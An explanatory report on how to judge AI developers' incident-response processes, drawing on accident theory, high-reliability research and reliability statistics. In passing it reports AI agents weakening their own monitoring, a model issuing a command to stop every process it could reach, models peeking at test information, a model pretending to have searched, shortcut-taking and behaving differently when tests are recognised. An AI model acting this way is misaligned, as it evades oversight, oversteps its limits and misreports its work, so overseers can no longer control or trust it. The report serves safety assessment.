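# Judging whether an organisation's safety processes are reliable when its systems' outputs cannot be predicted

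## What it means for a safety process to be reliable

A safety process is a standing arrangement of people, rules and tools meant to prevent, notice or limit harm. Hospitals run resuscitation teams, nuclear plants train control-room crews in emergency procedures, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) assign staff to take charge when a model behaves in a harmful or unexplained way. Engineers often judge a safeguard against a list of what could go wrong, but nobody has a complete list for an advanced AI model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet. The company therefore releases each new model without knowing everything it will do.

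A developer that cannot predict how a model will behave can still check, before release, whether news of strange behaviour at three in the morning would reach someone who understands it and has the authority to stop it. The answer may well be no. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), only the highest of OpenAI's severity ratings pages its security team at once, and two real episodes in which coding agents weakened internal monitoring both got lower ratings.

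### Three degrees of unpredictability

People call a system unpredictable in three different situations. In the mildest, individual outputs can't be predicted, but the frequency of each kind of output is known. Some AI misbehaviour is roughly like this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies and compared the rates with those observed after release. Across 60 pairings of a misbehaviour with a release, forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, which is close enough for a team to plan its staffing around them.

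Forecasting is harder when the frequencies change because people find new uses or a new version replaces the old one. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the company's own instructions to the model make that comparison less clear. For GPT-5.4, a naive forecast that every rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation came closer for eight of the eleven kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. In its worst forecast, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher, and a team staffed for that forecast would have been overwhelmed. The researchers traced most of the error to differences between the simulated and live environments, which they think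 they can fix.

The worst case is a kind of failure nobody has imagined. The misbehaviour behind that 21-fold miss was at first one of these. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and nobody had been tracking this. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release, but this behaviour was fairly common. A sample of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Old conversations may also never trigger a failure that depends on an ability only the new model has.

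Much of what worries safety teams about AI falls into the two harder situations, for two reasons. First, models gain new abilities. In 2026 OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured, as the company recounts in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Second, models increasingly recognise tests, which makes test results an unreliable guide to real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations.

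A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the 2026 evidence on that is mixed. On one task that tempts models to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version (57% against 53%). These figures come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) by the pseudonymous researcher peralice, who spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied did worse in a safety test than in roughly matched real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's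 *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Telling a model that it was in a test changed the results little, but telling it the test's purpose changed them a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. In simulated robot control, *SayDo* (2026) recorded unsafe behaviour in 24% of the episodes where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test and 39% of the others, yet found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes.

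The size and direction of the gap therefore depend on the model and the test. A model's written reasoning is not enough to show whether it recognised a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests far more often than its predecessor when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%) but mentioned them unprompted far less often (2.3% against 11.0%). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), which cites those figures, tested methods for detecting unspoken recognition from a model's internal activity and found none that worked reliably. Anthropic reports that internal signs linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company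 has barely estimated how this recognition changed the model's behaviour.

### The five steps of a response

People responding to a failure nobody imagined still have to take familiar steps. A person or a system has to notice the failure (detection). The warning has to reach someone with the authority and knowledge to act (escalation). That person has to choose what to do, usually with limited information (decision). Someone then has to limit the harm by blocking an account, withdrawing a tool or shutting the model down (containment). Afterwards, the organisation has to repair the damage, restore service and change whatever went badly (recovery).

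The incident team, meaning the people assigned to take charge, is involved from escalation to the end, because someone must receive the warning. The communication channel carries the warning up and the order to act back down, so if it fails, both escalation and containment can fail. Spare capacity, which is staff, time, computing power or equipment left unused in normal work, is easier to overlook. An analyst with a full queue will not examine an odd alert closely. Engineers may need free machines to search the logs while the service keeps running, and customers who rely on a model need a fallback before anyone can comfortably switch it off.

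O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), of the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made an early attempt to set all this out for AI developers in *Deployment Corrections*. They borrowed a four-stage framework from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. Monitoring and analysis covers detection and escalation, and execution covers decision and containment. Preparation comes before any of the five steps and gets the most detailed advice.

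Much of that advice applies to the 3 a.m. question. O'Brien and colleagues want the process to have one clear owner, and suggest as a template the security operations centre, a team that typically works round the clock. They want a chain of command for when the top decision-makers cannot be reached. They raise the option of letting several people halt a system, as any worker on a Toyota production line could by pulling a cord. They propose graded containment measures, from blocking single users, through limits on speed, features or permitted uses, to full shutdown, partly so that acting early is less disruptive. They also ask for training that covers risks nobody has yet identified, including general thresholds for severity, temporary measures to use during an investigation, and points at which to escalate.

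The framework is a proposal reasoned from other industries, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether developers who adopt it respond any better. They wrote for models that customers reach through an interface the developer controls. The framework is therefore of little use for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) anyone can download, and it would need some adapting to cover use inside a company, which is where OpenAI's 2026 episodes took place. Uptake looked slow at first. More than a year later, Neilon (2024) judged in *From Crisis to Control* that the published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked detailed plans for responding to incidents after release, though a company may have better plans than it publishes.

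### Reliability on demand

A demand is an occasion when people need a safety process, and reliability on demand is the probability that the process then works. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures, which suits a machine that runs all day. It suits an incident team less well, because the team spends most of its time waiting and a fault such as a flat pager battery causes no trouble until someone pages them.

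"Its job" has to include a deadline, or almost any process succeeds eventually. A usable version might be that someone with the power to halt the model sees the warning within fifteen minutes and contains the problem within an hour. Because each step depends on the ones before it, the overall figure is a product:

R = P(detected) × P(escalated, if detected) × P(right decision, if escalated) × P(contained, if rightly decided) × P(recovered, if contained)

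If every factor is 0.95, R is about 0.77, so the process fails on nearly one demand in four. For R to reach 0.95, each step has to work about 99% of the time.

Reliability also depends on which demands the process faces. Suppose a process handles 99% of familiar emergencies and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and one emergency in ten is unfamiliar. Its reliability is then about 94%. If a new model makes half the emergencies unfamiliar, reliability drops to about 75%, although nobody has changed the process or become worse at the job. A developer that measured only the familiar cases would still report 99%.

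A reliable process does not make a reliable system. With R at 0.95, a company that faces 20 demands a year should expect one failed response; if its models misbehave ten times as often, it should expect ten. Reliable parts do not guarantee safety either. The textbook chapter *Safety* borrows an example from the engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A tank with thinner walls and a relief valve can be safer. The chapter recommends treating machine-learned models as unreliable components and building safeguards around them, and an incident process is one such safeguard.

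Good outcomes are weak evidence too, since luck can hide a broken process. After its 2026 pause, OpenAI replayed earlier situations with new safeguards in place. One of the actions the safeguards missed was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop in its working environment. The command timed out and OpenAI rated the case low in severity, but the safeguards had played no part in that outcome. In an episode described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model's unexpected action during a faulty test also caused no damage, but it set off a security alert. A record of harm alone would not distinguish the two events, even though detection worked only in the second.

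A team can also do everything right and still respond too late. O'Brien and colleagues point out that once a model has sent a user dangerous instructions, the potential damage is done. They would use automatic blocks for such cases.

### Anticipation and resilience

An organisation has to decide how much to spend on dangers it can name and how much on a general ability to cope. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter sent days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) described a conflict between anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means finding particular dangers and preventing them before they do harm, while resilience means being able to deal with the unexpected once it has happened. For an AI developer, anticipation includes a filter against requests for weapon designs and a written plan in case a model is stolen. Resilience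 includes a rota that always has somebody awake, the authority to pause any model for any reason, and a few engineers with uncommitted time.

Wildavsky argued that people can imagine endlessly more evils than have ever occurred, so guarding against all of them is ruinously expensive and takes money from the resources needed to respond. An organisation that tries to do so is surprised less often but is less able to respond when it is. He also thought that relying on resilience alone would overload the capacity to respond, so he proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they came. In his later book, *Searching for Safety*, he favoured resilience more firmly, accepting that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm but arguing that resilience is usually the better strategy.

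The argument for resilience assumes that people can survive errors and learn from them. It fits a misbehaving chatbot much better than a stolen model, which nobody can recover. Wildavsky's resilience also relied partly on variety, such as having several energy sources so that if one failed, others kept running. A company that runs one model in all its products has little such variety. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, examined the kinds of threat for which people tend to recommend resilience and found conventional risk analysis comparably suitable. But a developer cannot write a specific plan for failures nobody has imagined, so it has to rely more on general capacity to respond.

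That capacity is hard to measure because nobody can list every surprise that a rota should withstand, whereas an engineer can test a filter against the requests it should stop.

### Where evidence can come from

Theories of organisations and accidents predict which arrangements should cope. Some start from high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than its hazards would suggest. Calculations can show how many people or channels a response needs, provided their assumptions hold. Trials compare teams that differ in training or in how they hand over work, usually on emergencies the researchers chose. Drills and fault injection (deliberately breaking part of a working system) create demands on a safety process without waiting for real ones. Operating records show how the process handled real demands, but only those that somebody noticed and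 recorded. Accident investigations reconstruct single cases in depth, such as the Hugging Face incident. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes how OpenAI models focused on solving a cybersecurity test tried to access information about the test. Audits check whether a process exists, whether staff follow it and whether it works, but a good audit result is useful only if it is associated with fewer accidents.

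## What theories of organisations and accidents predict

An assessor visiting an AI developer could look at many things, from the length of the incident team's shifts to who may switch off a model. Researchers have argued for decades about which of these matter, drawing mostly on cases involving reactors, warships and spacecraft. They disagree about whether any amount of care can prepare an organisation for a failure that nobody foresaw.

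### Normal accidents

The most pessimistic theory, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. His encyclopedia entry on it, *Accidents, Normal*, starts from the premise that every part of a system can fail, including its design, procedures and operators, which is why people add safeguards. Occasionally, though, two or more small failures interact in a way that no designer anticipated, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators.

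Perrow thinks a system must be both interactively complex and tightly coupled to be prone to what he calls normal accidents. Interactive complexity means the parts affect each other in ways that are hard to see, for instance through shared components, feedback loops and indirect measurements. Tight coupling means there is little slack, so steps can't wait or change order, and a failure spreads before anyone understands it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so the cause of a failure is easy to see. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow calls these accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, however rare they are.

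At Three Mile Island four things failed, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Three of the failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half the core melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest.

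Added safeguards can therefore cause failures, since each one is another part that can break or interact with the others. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe an example from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake by adding an automatic shutdown that also wipes the logs its incident team needs.

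The theory predicts that staff will sometimes be unable to understand a failure in the time they have, however well they have prepared. It also predicts trouble over who should be in charge. A system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs central command, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole, but it also needs local discretion, because only the people next to a fault can make sense of it. Perrow doubted that one organisation could do both, and wanted society to abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

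Perrow's theory is hard to test. He gives no accident rate, so a decade with few accidents doesn't refute it. The best counterevidence would be a large group of complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents kept falling towards zero as operators took more care, without anyone simplifying the systems. But people would first have to agree on which accidents to count. Perrow says that the Bhopal chemical disaster and the Chernobyl explosion were not true system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) had listed both as meeting his criteria.

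Perrow concedes that most disasters, including the famous ones, come from avoidable mistakes. If he is right, ordinary care could prevent many disasters, even where some accidents are inevitable.

In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) argue that giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder to comprehend and so produces more normal accidents. They reason from normal accident theory and don't count accidents. Coupling varies a lot between products. A user can ignore a chatbot's answer, but an agent that edits live software and starts other agents can take many steps before anyone reads the log.

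### High-reliability organisations

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, asked how some organisations had avoided failure despite having many opportunities to fail. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control, and a Californian utility's power grid and nuclear plant.

Aircraft carriers puzzled the researchers most, because flight operations ran with few serious errors even though almost the whole crew changed every forty months or so and many of the sailors were about twenty. Rochlin and colleagues found that even the lowest-ranking sailors on the flight deck had a duty to suspend operations if they saw danger, without asking anyone. Superiors might criticise the decision later, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong.

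They also watched how crews set the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft. For each landing, operators must set four engines for the aircraft's weight and speed, while as many as a dozen people listen in for mistakes. By April 1987, aircraft had landed on the USS Enterprise 250,000 times, which required about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft due to a setting error. Experienced staff guessed that there had been six or seven serious errors across the entire fleet in twenty years. But the Navy did not document errors that someone corrected in time, so the record can't show whether operators rarely made mistakes or listeners often caught them.

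Spare capacity was part of the design. Some units normally worked below their limit so that they could take on another unit's tasks, and many officers knew several jobs besides their own. When the Navy shortened one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment.

In *Organizing for High Reliability*, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999) distilled this kind of research into five attributes, which they describe as habits of collective attention. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) restated them as things people do, which makes them easier to check. The last column of the table below lists what an assessor might look for at an AI developer. These checks would need testing before anyone relied on them.

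| Attribute | What people do | What an assessor could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and treat a quiet spell as a sign of poor vigilance | What staff changed after each of the last ten near misses |
| Reluctance to simplify | Bring in different kinds of expert and review explanations adversarially | Whether incident reports record rival explanations and who argued for them |
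| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group that always knows the state of the system | Whether the person on duty knows which models are live and which monitors are off |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise improvising and forming new teams | Whether drills include problems with no written procedure |
| Underspecified structures | Let expertise decide, and let anyone halt operations | When a junior employee last stopped something, and how that person's career went afterwards |

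The answer to the question about the junior employee may be the hardest to fake. Weick and colleagues describe an engineer who received champagne for admitting a costly error, and a sailor whose superiors commended him for reporting a lost tool even though the report grounded every aircraft. Raw counts of reports are less informative. Weick and colleagues cite a finding that better-led nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more open about them.

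These researchers also answered Perrow, arguing that attentive staff understand more of a system's complexity and loosen its coupling by interrupting a process. They found that decisions followed rank in routine work but shifted to whoever had the expertise when the pace rose, so the same organisation could be centralised day to day and decentralised in an emergency. The theory therefore predicts that staff will notice an unforeseen failure while it is small and contain it. It would count against the theory if organisations with all five attributes suffered as many serious accidents as similar organisations without them.

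### Sagan's comparison

The political scientist Scott Sagan's *The limits of safety* (1993) used formerly classified archives to show that American nuclear weapons had a much worse safety history than it had seemed. Lost bombers carrying nuclear weapons had flown into the Soviet warning net. Air Force officers had tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders. During the Cuban missile crisis, false warnings led pilots and radar operators to believe that the United States was under nuclear attack. The weapons had looked like a good case for the optimists because the military had discipline, money, layers of safeguards and strong reasons to be careful, and no weapon had ever detonated by accident.

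Sagan examined these events through both theories. According to Perrow, who was not a neutral reporter, the high-reliability theory fared worse. Sagan added that care often fell short because people facing great uncertainty can attend to only part of it, and because groups inside an organisation protect their own interests. Training was ineffective as a result, and the organisations often failed to learn from accidents or drew lessons that made things worse.

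The history does not settle the argument, because despite the failures, the arsenal never produced an accidental detonation. Either the safeguards caught enough of the failures or the country was lucky, and it is hard to tell which from the archives. In the closing passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan judges that the military did worse than people knew but better than they should reasonably have expected. He blames the problems on the inherent limits of organisational safety and rejects the idea that the organisations were incompetent.

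For an assessor, Sagan's sources matter more than his conclusion. He needed classified records to find the close calls, and anyone who had counted only disasters would have judged the nuclear arsenal much safer than it was. Someone judging an AI developer from its public statements has the same problem.

### How strong is the high-reliability evidence?

The researchers chose their organisations because those organisations had succeeded. Looking back after thirty years, Roberts concedes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that most work in the field still does this. Without comparing them to similar organisations that failed, nobody can tell which practices made the difference. Roberts retells an apocryphal story about an officer inspecting an artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody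 knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that the man was holding the horses, which were no longer there. Roberts suspects that high-reliability organisations have relics like this too. An AI developer that copies the Navy has no way of knowing which of the Navy's practices are relics.

Perrow makes the reverse complaint about accident investigations. Investigators blame two conditions that were present before an accident, but nobody visits the plants that had both conditions and no accident.

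The definition of high reliability is also loose. Roberts once proposed that an organisation is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues point out that almost any surviving hazardous business would meet this definition, because one can imagine a failure at every second of the day. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity, and by that measure carrier landings are relatively dangerous.

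Their more damaging objection is that the researchers studied easy systems. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors with few links between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. A peacetime carrier can delay or divert its aircraft. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini themselves wrote that such organisations work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Dulac and colleagues contrast this with the Space Shuttle, which flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems across a little over 4,000 of its most critical components. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the fuel tank but still did not fully understand why.

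AI developers are much closer to the Shuttle programme. The listeners on a carrier catch errors because they know what a correct landing sounds like. People who watch a newly released model lack comparable knowledge, since some of its normal behaviour is unknown even to its makers. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem that doesn't arise when inspecting arresting gear. These differences weaken the case for applying the carrier findings about detection to AI developers. A rule that lets a junior employee halt operations should transfer better, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the fault.

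Another difficulty is that the researchers studied only parts of organisations. The utility in their sample, Pacific Gas and Electric, later had the San Bruno pipeline explosion, which Roberts lists among failures to operate reliably. A well-run incident team is similarly poor evidence about the rest of a company. The aircraft carriers also had lapses under strain. The Enterprise, one of the ships in the study, ran aground off San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues thought that a difficult exercise, which combined two usually held separately, might have contributed.

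The defenders can reasonably reply that they had to study successes because they wanted to learn how organisations prone to failure had avoided it. A few long successes can also be evidence against the claim that certain systems are bound to fail, even if they can't show what caused the success. Rochlin and colleagues gave reason to doubt that the ships are simple, reporting that probably nobody in the Navy knew every task involved in running one. Crews had relearned the work at sea, with little of it written down, when jets replaced propeller aircraft and angled decks replaced straight ones.

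Rochlin later proposed firmer criteria for the category. Among other things, the organisation must deliver both safety and high performance, cannot easily trade one for the other, and cannot learn by trial and error because its first error might be its last. Several of these criteria describe the demands on an organisation, not its record, so researchers could use them to pick a sample before looking at who had accidents. That would answer much of the criticism. Rochlin and colleagues also made at least one forecast that could have proved wrong. They expected the Soviet Navy, new to large carriers, to need several training cycles of two or three years each before it approached Western performance, and to lose lives on the way unless it was remarkably lucky.

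Some researchers think the two schools describe different periods in an organisation's life. Williams and Yampolskiy summarise the version by Shrivastava and colleagues, in which good practices work for a time, but staff gradually depart from written procedure because a looser way is quicker. An emergency then requires close coordination that people no longer practise, and a normal accident follows. This is plausible, though it makes both theories harder to refute, since defenders can always say that an organisation had stopped being highly reliable before its accident. An assessor can still use the idea by measuring the gap between what the procedure requires and what staff do on an ordinary day, especially after a long period without trouble.

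### Leveson and control structures

Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind the gas-tank example, thinks both schools confuse reliability with safety. The standard case is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated these as a sign that the craft had landed and shut down the engines, and the craft crashed. According to Dulac and colleagues, the legs and the software both worked exactly as specified, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

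People can also be reliable but unsafe. The operators at Three Mile Island followed their training, while operators elsewhere have prevented accidents by ignoring instructions that did not fit the situation. Dulac and colleagues would call the operators who ignored instructions unreliable but safe. An assessor who scores an incident team on how closely it follows procedures would therefore reward the wrong people in some emergencies, probably the unfamiliar ones.

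Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first write down what must never happen, such as two aircraft coming closer than a minimum distance. For each of these constraints, they ask who or what enforces it, how the enforcer would learn that it is starting to fail, and whether the enforcer's understanding of the system is still accurate. They then ask the same questions about managers and regulators, because each level constrains the one below.

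The method can reveal gaps in oversight like the one in Walkerton, Ontario, where contaminated drinking water made about 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had eliminated a government laboratory that tested drinking water. Private companies took over the testing, but the rules did not require them to report contamination to the responsible ministries, so the officials who were supposed to oversee the water no longer had the information to do it. Dulac and colleagues think such a gap often appears when one part of a system changes and the others do not. An AI developer risks the same gap whenever it releases a new model and keeps the old monitor.

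Leveson's approach is more hopeful than Perrow's. Dulac and colleagues accept that redundancy can backfire but criticise Perrow for considering no other engineering remedy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. They can limit the damage from an accident without foreseeing every cause, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing why the ship will sink. For AI, a similar safeguard would be a way to revoke all of an agent's access at once, whatever it is doing and why, though this would not help with a stolen model.

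Leveson's theory predicts that unforeseen failures will do the most harm where information is missing or out of date. But almost any accident looks like inadequate control in hindsight, so explaining old accidents is a weak test of the theory. A better test would be to have some analysts map an organisation's controls in advance while others used a different method, and then count how many later failures each group had anticipated. If the analysts who mapped controls anticipated no more failures than the others, that would count against the theory.

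### Woods and the edge of capacity

David Woods, another systems researcher, studies what happens as demand approaches a team's limit. Every team can handle only a limited range of problems, and surprises push it towards the edge of that range. Some teams can extend the range by borrowing people, dropping less urgent work or changing their methods, an ability Woods calls graceful extensibility. Brittle teams, which lack this ability, cope well until they reach the edge and then collapse.

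The collapse can be sudden because staff on a struggling team often work harder, which keeps results looking normal until their reserves run out. Woods also argues that organisations tend to use up their margins in good times. If a better tool halves the time an analyst needs for each alert, managers will be tempted to assign twice as many.

According to this theory, a team survives a surprise if it can add capacity faster than the problem grows. An assessor can learn little about this ability from average response times on ordinary days, and would do better to ask how close the team came to its limit last year, who noticed, and how long help took to arrive from another department. The carriers' habit of running some units below capacity fits the theory well. The theory would be weaker if teams with no spare capacity and no one to call on handled surprises as well as teams with both.

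AI incidents may be unusually hard on brittle teams because a single model serves many customers. Hospital emergencies mostly arrive separately, but one faulty release can produce thousands of reports in an afternoon, all going to the same few people.

### Deciding where to deploy and when to stop

Dietterich drew on high-reliability research to argue that AI magnifies the effects of human error, so in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organisation. Where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve that, he concluded, nobody should deploy the technology.

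Dietterich's example is face recognition in policing. Over 15 deployments at public events, the South Wales police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and received 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. He could imagine the force coping with this, because officers at an event can check each alarm by hand and look for patterns in the errors. But he could not imagine an officer with a body camera coping with it while facing someone believed to be armed, because that officer would have no time to check.

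The argument is stronger than the research behind it, because the officer's problem is a lack of slack, which Perrow would call tight coupling, and that remains a problem whether or not the five attributes prevent accidents. Dietterich does not say how anyone would establish beforehand that an organisation can achieve high reliability. The rule is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the surrounding organisation might be a hospital, a bank or one person at home. Dietterich also proposed that AI systems should watch the human team for overconfidence and complacency and have the power to halt operations. Perrow's readers might worry that this adds another safeguard that can fail.

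In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) doubt that unforeseeable interactions are the main problem. In their reading of past disasters, people usually knew about the danger but the organisation did not act. For example, staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt its bonds. The bank responded by changing assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that made the bank fail.

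If Kroll and colleagues are right, many failures occur at escalation and decision, after somebody has already detected the problem. They accept that a good safety culture makes it easier to speak up, but engineers did speak up before the Challenger launch, and managers launched anyway. (Diane Vaughan has studied how NASA came to accept such risks as normal.) Appointing an official critic may not help much either, since experiments with assigned devil's advocates found limited effects when colleagues treated the dissent as a formality. Kroll and colleagues say the important thing is whether the organisation has agreed beforehand that a given concern will be decisive, so that people do not have to win the argument again each time.

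Their evidence has the opposite bias to the Berkeley group's. They chose disasters to study, and after a disaster one can usually find somebody who gave a warning. To judge how much weight a warning deserves, one would also need to know about the warnings that managers ignored without consequence.

Agreeing beforehand is harder still when nobody can name the concern. But a developer can promise to stop under conditions that don't depend on what the model does. It could pause a model whenever monitoring has been down for ten minutes, or whenever the incident team has spent an hour on an incident without explaining it. The carrier rule works this way, because any sailor's alarm stops the flying and the discussion comes later. Such rules can also commit an organisation to the wrong response. OpenAI's threshold for paging its security team may be an example, since both of its monitoring episodes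 fell below it. An assessor should therefore ask when a rule last forced the company to accept a delay it did not want. If that has never happened, the company may have set its thresholds too high, or people may be finding ways round them.

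## What can be calculated about teams, channels and spare capacity

Unlike these theories, formulas from statistics and engineering can help a manager decide whether to hire another incident team or how often to test the pagers. Most can be worked out on a pocket calculator. But every formula assumes something about the demands, and a system that behaves in unforeseen ways can violate that assumption.

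### Clean records

Suppose an incident team has passed all of its last twenty drills, which are rehearsals of the response to an invented emergency. If the process fails a fraction p of demands, and one result has no bearing on the next, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a run this good would happen less than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

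For twenty drills this upper bound is 14%, so a team with a perfect record could still be failing one demand in seven. Getting the bound under 1% takes 299 drills without a failure. A company that relied on real incidents instead, and had twenty a year, would need fifteen years without a failure to get there.

Surgeons use the same shortcut. As keyhole surgery spread in the 1990s, some surgeons claimed to have had no deaths or complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded them that after n patients without such an event, the risk could still be as high as 3/n.

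Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AI models. AdvBench, a test set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to show that a model gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time, but it is nearly useless for a harm that occurs once in a thousand prompts. A model with that rate would give no harmful answers on the test 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate 77% of the time, so a clean result does little to distinguish them.

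Harder tests can get round some of this. If a bad team would fail a drill 90% of the time and a good team only 10%, a single pass multiplies the odds that the team is good by nine. In Kaur's illustration, ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence. The drill's failure rates are hard to know, and nobody has measured them for AI incident teams. Even without exact rates, the same reasoning explains why an easy drill, which both teams would pass, provides almost no evidence however often people repeat it.

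### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 applied this arithmetic to software that must almost never fail, such as aircraft controls with a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for some time without failing. The assessor should give it only a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing, so expecting a billion hours without failure requires first observing a billion such hours.

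In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure in a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights. With ten copies running at once, the expected wait is about 114,000 years.

Fixing faults along the way doesn't help much, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a command and control system. At the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the program's average interval between failures at that point. At the 130th, it was 70 times. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the earlier test record describes the program as it was before the fix. Similarly, when an incident team rewrites its procedures after a bad drill, the changes can introduce new faults, and the earlier drill results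 describe the old procedures.

No incident team needs to be as reliable as an aircraft's controls. Some readers also took the 1993 argument too literally, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever proposed a fixed numerical limit. What testing can show depends on how much testing is feasible, and faster computers had made much more simulated testing feasible. As the number of tests grows, they say, doubts about the tests themselves matter more, such as whether the scoring catches every failure. An AI developer could run a million invented alerts through an automatic monitor overnight and still have this problem, but it could not put a human team through a million drills.

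The scoring also has to record false alarms and missed dangers separately. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that when records count a classifier's failures without separating the two kinds, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to interpret the records cautiously.

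### Bayesian replies

The 3/n rule uses only the drill record, but an assessor usually knows something else about the team. Bayesian methods include this knowledge as a prior, a spread of beliefs about the failure rate before the first drill, and update it with the drill results. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback think it is better to be candid about what one knows than to be conservative, because a deliberately pessimistic bound can mislead people who use it in later calculations. They also warn that different ways of representing ignorance can give conflicting advice. After twenty drills without a failure, two standard priors give expected failure rates of 4.5% and 2.4%, both far below the 14% bound.

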